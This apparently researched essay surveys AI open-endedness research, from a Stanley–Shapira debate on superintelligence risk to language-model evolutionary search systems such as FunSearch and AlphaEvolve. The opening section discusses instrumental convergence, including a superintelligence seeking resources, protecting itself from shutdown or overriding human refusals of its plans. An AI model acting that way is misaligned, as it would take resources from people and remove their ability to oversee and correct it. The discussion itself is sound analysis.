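The two men disagreed more directly about foresight. Stanley imagined people in 1844 trying to build a computer, a century before the early electronic computer ENIAC. He argued that they would have failed because they needed vacuum tubes, which came from research by people who were curious about electricity and had no computer in mind. Shapira replied that people in 1844 weren't intelligent enough, and that a superintelligence could have skipped vacuum tubes and gone straight to modern electronics. Stanley answered that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses but would still have to test them, since nobody can learn how the universe works without experiments.

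Stanley is right that intelligence can't replace evidence that nobody has collected. But a system that chose better experiments could reach a distant goal much sooner than people would, and Shapira's fears don't depend on perfect foresight. Stanley also rejected the more modest claim that AI will be far better than people at optimizing toward goals. He thought people might already be near the limit, but wasn't sure. He agreed that humans are better at this than chimpanzees, which makes it harder to see why the improvement should stop with humans.

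Stanley's exception for modest goals creates another difficulty. A superintelligence would know the steps to many more goals than people do, so it could pursue all of those goals very effectively and still be open-ended in its larger explorations.

Shapira then asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and protection from shutdown. Stanley did not expect this, because he did not think a superintelligence would organize itself around goals. When they discussed a system that became interested in going to Pluto, Shapira suggested that it might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, and that such an extreme effort for one would leave it too few opportunities to pursue the others. This is a plausible reason to expect less single-mindedness, but a system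 with many interests would need energy, materials and its own continued operation for all of them, so it might still compete with people for resources.

Stanley called open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and complained that optimists and pessimists alike were ignoring it. He did not claim that it would make AI safe. He thought the chance of catastrophe was above zero but would not give a number, because his estimate changed from day to day. He thought it would be unacceptable for humans to go extinct, and also unacceptable to give up the chance to relieve suffering with AI.

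When Shapira pressed him for a policy, Stanley suggested studying the institutions that have kept earlier open-ended processes under control. He also tentatively proposed requiring human approval for the largest decisions, perhaps forever. For example, a superintelligence would need permission to use half of the available resources for a gigantic particle accelerator. That rule would address Shapira's concern about resources and Stanley's about unpredictable exploration, but only if the system accepted a refusal. Stanley did not explain how people could ensure that it would.

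## What later research made of the team's method

Most later researchers adopted ELM's use of a language model as a mutation operator but did not retrain the model on edits from earlier searches, as ELM did. The team had hoped this retraining might keep a search productive for longer. Meyerson and colleagues compiled a table of research that combines evolution with generative models, in which ELM is the only 2022 entry that uses a large language model. The table lists 13 more from 2023, and 12 of those use a general-purpose model without further training.

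### Example programs in place of a trained model

The table appears in the paper that introduced Language Model Crossover (LMX). Lehman, by then at CarperAI, is the paper's only author from the ELM group. LMX does not use a diff model. A language model learns to continue text, so if a prompt contains three programs of the same kind, a likely continuation is a fourth. LMX picks a few parents at random from the population, joins their text into one prompt, and treats whatever the model writes next as their offspring. Selection then works as usual. The method is named after crossover, the evolutionary researchers' term for an operator that combines several parents.

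LMX needs no special training, and switching to a newer model can require changing only one line of code. It also works on anything a person can write as text. Meyerson and colleagues used it to evolve strings of zeros and ones, mathematical formulas, English sentences, prompts for an image generator, and Sodaracers.

The Sodarace experiment started from seven existing programs and drew 10,000 outputs from each model, with one, two or three parents in the prompt. More parents generally led to more filled cells in the MAP-Elites grid, and the largest of three models produced the fastest and most varied robots. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a single parent, the models produced no valid robots unless the prompt ended with the first line of the new function. The examples in the prompt seem to partly replace ELM's training on commits, but ELM's runs were a hundred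 times longer and used a different model, so the results don't show which operator is better.

Two other experiments help separate the model's contribution from the search's. On one dataset, LMX found formulas about as good as those from gplearn, a widely used genetic programming tool, but only with a model trained on scientific papers. With a general model of similar size, its formulas were worse. In the image experiment, LMX searched for prompts that would make a picture as red, green or blue as possible. A model given only this request, with no parent prompts to build on, soon stopped improving, and even prompts picked at random from a collection written by people eventually overtook it. LMX did much better than either, so the model alone was not enough, at least for this task.

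### Letting a model judge what is interesting

ELM could score a robot by the distance it traveled, but nobody has a formula for how interesting something is. Stanley, Lehman, Clune and others worked on this problem in two 2023 papers. Both start from the observation that people constantly write about what they find interesting, good or dull, so a model trained on that writing should have learned something about their judgments.

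In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) applied this to an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world. Earlier methods chose tasks on which the agent was making progress, but an agent can make progress on endless trivial variations. Once it can collect one piece of wood, for example, it can learn to collect two, then three. OMNI adds a second filter, using a language model to select tasks that would be interesting to learn next, given what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

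*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to creative writing. Its system runs a MAP-Elites search over texts such as short stories and poems. Language models write the variations, using LMX, and also judge each text's quality and place in the grid. The search filled more of the grid with good texts than methods without quality diversity did, and human readers agreed reasonably well with the judgments.

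An imitation of human taste is a practical substitute for a formula for interestingness, which is hard to define. However, the imitation then becomes a score like any other, and a search can find things that score well without being good. In a small example from the LMX experiments, a search rewrote gloomy quotations while a neural network rated how positive each sentence was. When the search moved far from the original wording, it often produced text like "You are the best that ever happened to me!", repeated several times. Such text could have the highest score in its cell because the score did not penalize repetition.

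A model's judgments of quality are also learned from what people have already written. It may recognize a good story in a familiar genre but miss the value of something unprecedented, which is what an open-ended process most needs to keep. In the creative writing experiments, the researchers still chose the features that defined the grid, such as genre or type of ending, so the space of possible discoveries stayed finite.

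### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind made the approach widely known by using it on open problems in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced a system called FunSearch. The user supplies a program with one unfinished function, a trivial first version of that function, and a second program that scores the results. FunSearch then repeats the following steps:

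1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favoring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score, labeled version 0 and version 1.
2. A language model writes version 2.
3. The system runs the new version. If it works, it goes into a database with its score.

The database consists of separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of them and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. This keeps the whole search from settling on one mediocre idea.

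The best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three on a line, in an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. FunSearch evolved a function that ranks the points, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, and a typical result took about a million samples from the model.

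A related result depended on researchers reading a program that FunSearch had produced. The program had slightly improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This made it possible to work in more dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. The first program was a stepping stone in Stanley's sense, which the researchers could recognize from its code but not from its 0.0004 gain in score.

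AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, while FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and other programs for inspiration from its database, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user provides. A language model replies with a diff, the system applies it, and the user's evaluation code scores the result. With newer models, AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions.

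AlphaEvolve's most famous result is in multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved an optimization program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Mathematicians already knew of methods that used fewer than 49, but those either worked only in special number systems or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

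AlphaEvolve has more in common with ELM than FunSearch does. AlphaEvolve and ELM both use diffs, and AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues also tested whether evolution was necessary by giving the model the same starting program every time. Performance dropped clearly on both problems they tried, which agrees with the LMX image experiment.

Novikov and colleagues did not retrain the model on its successes, but they call this a natural next step. AlphaEvolve did find a better way to divide up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, which cut total training time by 1%. This is a modest practical success for the hope expressed in ELM of a process that improves its own means of discovery. Novikov and colleagues describe such gains as moderate and say that each cycle takes months.

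### Successors in 2026

Many open systems now follow the same plan, and no common test establishes which is strongest, but *CodeEvolve* (2025, revised 2026) gives a direct comparison. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and it outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9 when all three had the same budget. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), CodeEvolve runs several islands and keeps a MAP-Elites archive. It gives its models good programs from elsewhere in the search as inspiration and also evolves the wording of its prompts. The archive is the clearest feature it shares with ELM.

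Other researchers have instead removed most of the evolutionary algorithm. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a Python script that calls a language model once per round and keeps only the best program so far, with no population or archive. For $28, it broke ten records on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known ways to pack circles. This result is consistent with AlphaEvolve's test, because the script still builds each attempt on earlier progress. But it suggests that for some problems with a precise score, a capable model needs very little of the variety that quality diversity algorithms were designed to preserve.

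### How much these systems owe to ELM

Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite the ELM paper in their abstract as an existing approach whose limits FunSearch extends. Later they call ELM the first study to show that a language model, coupled with a program that scores its output, can produce a self-improvement loop. They also cite LMX for a similar way of building prompts, and a 2016 paper on quality diversity, co-written by Stanley, for its method of keeping programs diverse.

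These citations show that ELM came first and that FunSearch's developers saw their work as part of the same line of research, but not that they got the idea from ELM. FunSearch gives the model several programs and has it write the next, which is closer to LMX than to ELM's diff model.

The link to AlphaEvolve is weaker. Novikov and colleagues say their system extends FunSearch, and they mention ELM among "other efforts" that combine language models with evolution. Any influence from Stanley's team therefore probably came through FunSearch or general familiarity with the field. AlphaEvolve also draws on MAP-Elites, but Mouret and Clune published that algorithm seven years before the ELM paper, so its use is not evidence of ELM's influence.

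Within evolutionary computation, ELM's standing is clearer. Gurkan and colleagues call it "seminal" and credit it with opening this whole line of research.

### Search with a stated goal

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve all improve solutions to a problem that a person has supplied. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), using such systems requires that a program can express the solution and that a computer can score it safely and reliably. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for the commercial version, Google Cloud asks customers for working code and the measures by which they want it improved. Stanley's team had used a score in Sodarace only to prepare for a search without a final goal, but later researchers found that this preparatory step was valuable in itself.

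The success of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also poses a problem for the objective paradox. AlphaEvolve improved on a 56-year-old result by following a score, even though the goal was ambitious by most standards and nobody knew the steps in advance. Stanley could answer that the goal was narrow and the score unusually informative. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the score shows how much a solution has improved, and they considered theorem proving unsuitable because a proof usually just succeeds or fails. Stanley's answer would be reasonable, but he would have to accept that the paradox depends less on a goal's ambition than on whether someone can find a score with useful intermediate values.

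There is better evidence for a weaker form of Stanley's argument. Novikov and colleagues report that asking AlphaEvolve to improve several measures at once often led to better results on a single measure, even when that was the only one they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied ideas to work from. Mouret and Clune had made much the same case for MAP-Elites.

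Finding a useful score can take long exploration. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They discovered hidden constraints and better ways to reward progress only by running experiments and examining the results. AlphaEvolve's search had a fixed goal at any moment, but its users kept revising that goal in response to what they saw, so any open-ended process here includes the users.

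### Whether language models can sustain variety

A search without a final goal needs its mutation operator to keep producing new forms. The most direct evidence that language models may fail at this comes from an experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, in which long chains of mutations kept returning to the same few program structures.

They used a small language for controlling an agent on a grid, with instructions such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?". To separate real changes from superficial ones, they reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the arrangement of loops and conditions but removes the specific actions, directions and tests. Replacing "left" with "right", for example, produces a new program with the same skeleton. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, fast model, and combined 50 wordings of the mutation request with three starting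 programs, for 150 chains of 300 mutations each. There was no selection, so any loss of variety had to come from the mutation procedure.

The model's median chain visited about 10 skeletons. Chains of ordinary subtree mutation, run from the same starting programs, visited about 143 on average, so the language allowed much more variety. Most of the model's chains produced new programs for the first 50 to 100 steps and then largely stopped. Some ended up alternating between two programs.

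The wording of the request made a surprisingly large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 further chains for each of four wordings:

| Request to the model | Average number of different programs | Average number of different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
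| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

One of ELM's three commit messages, "Small change to make_walker function", resembles the request that produced the least structural variety. ELM may not have had the same effect, but the wording of its commit messages may have mattered more than it appeared to in 2022.

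The table also contains the best evidence on the other side, since the request for exploratory changes produced about as much variety as random mutation. The choice of model also mattered when Gurkan and colleagues compared seven of them. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and a single skeleton in 300 steps. GPT-5 Mini, when allowed to reason before answering, produced up to 225 skeletons and in its best chain never repeated a program. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. The comparison had only one chain for each combination of model and request, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, it makes a permanent limit on language models seem unlikely. The loss of variety looks more like a common default that researchers need to check for, especially since similar requests sometimes gave very different results.

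The experiment measured only the form of programs. Two programs with the same skeleton can behave quite differently, and random mutation produced many skeletons but perhaps few useful programs. Open-endedness depends on whether a model can keep producing behavior that is both new and worthwhile.

Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, come closer to measuring this. They trained a language model to make low, medium or high-strength mutations on request, with strength defined as how much the program's behavior differs from its parent's. Like ELM's retraining, this method tries to improve the mutation operator. Across 252 searches, the training made the size of the changes match the request more closely and helped the searches find good programs within a fixed budget. For small to moderate changes in behavior, mutating a plain-language description of the program also preserved more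 of the parent's performance. In principle, such a model could make larger changes when a search is running out of new behavior. But experiments with a fixed budget can't show how long that would work, and larger changes alone would not create the new problems that strong open-endedness requires.
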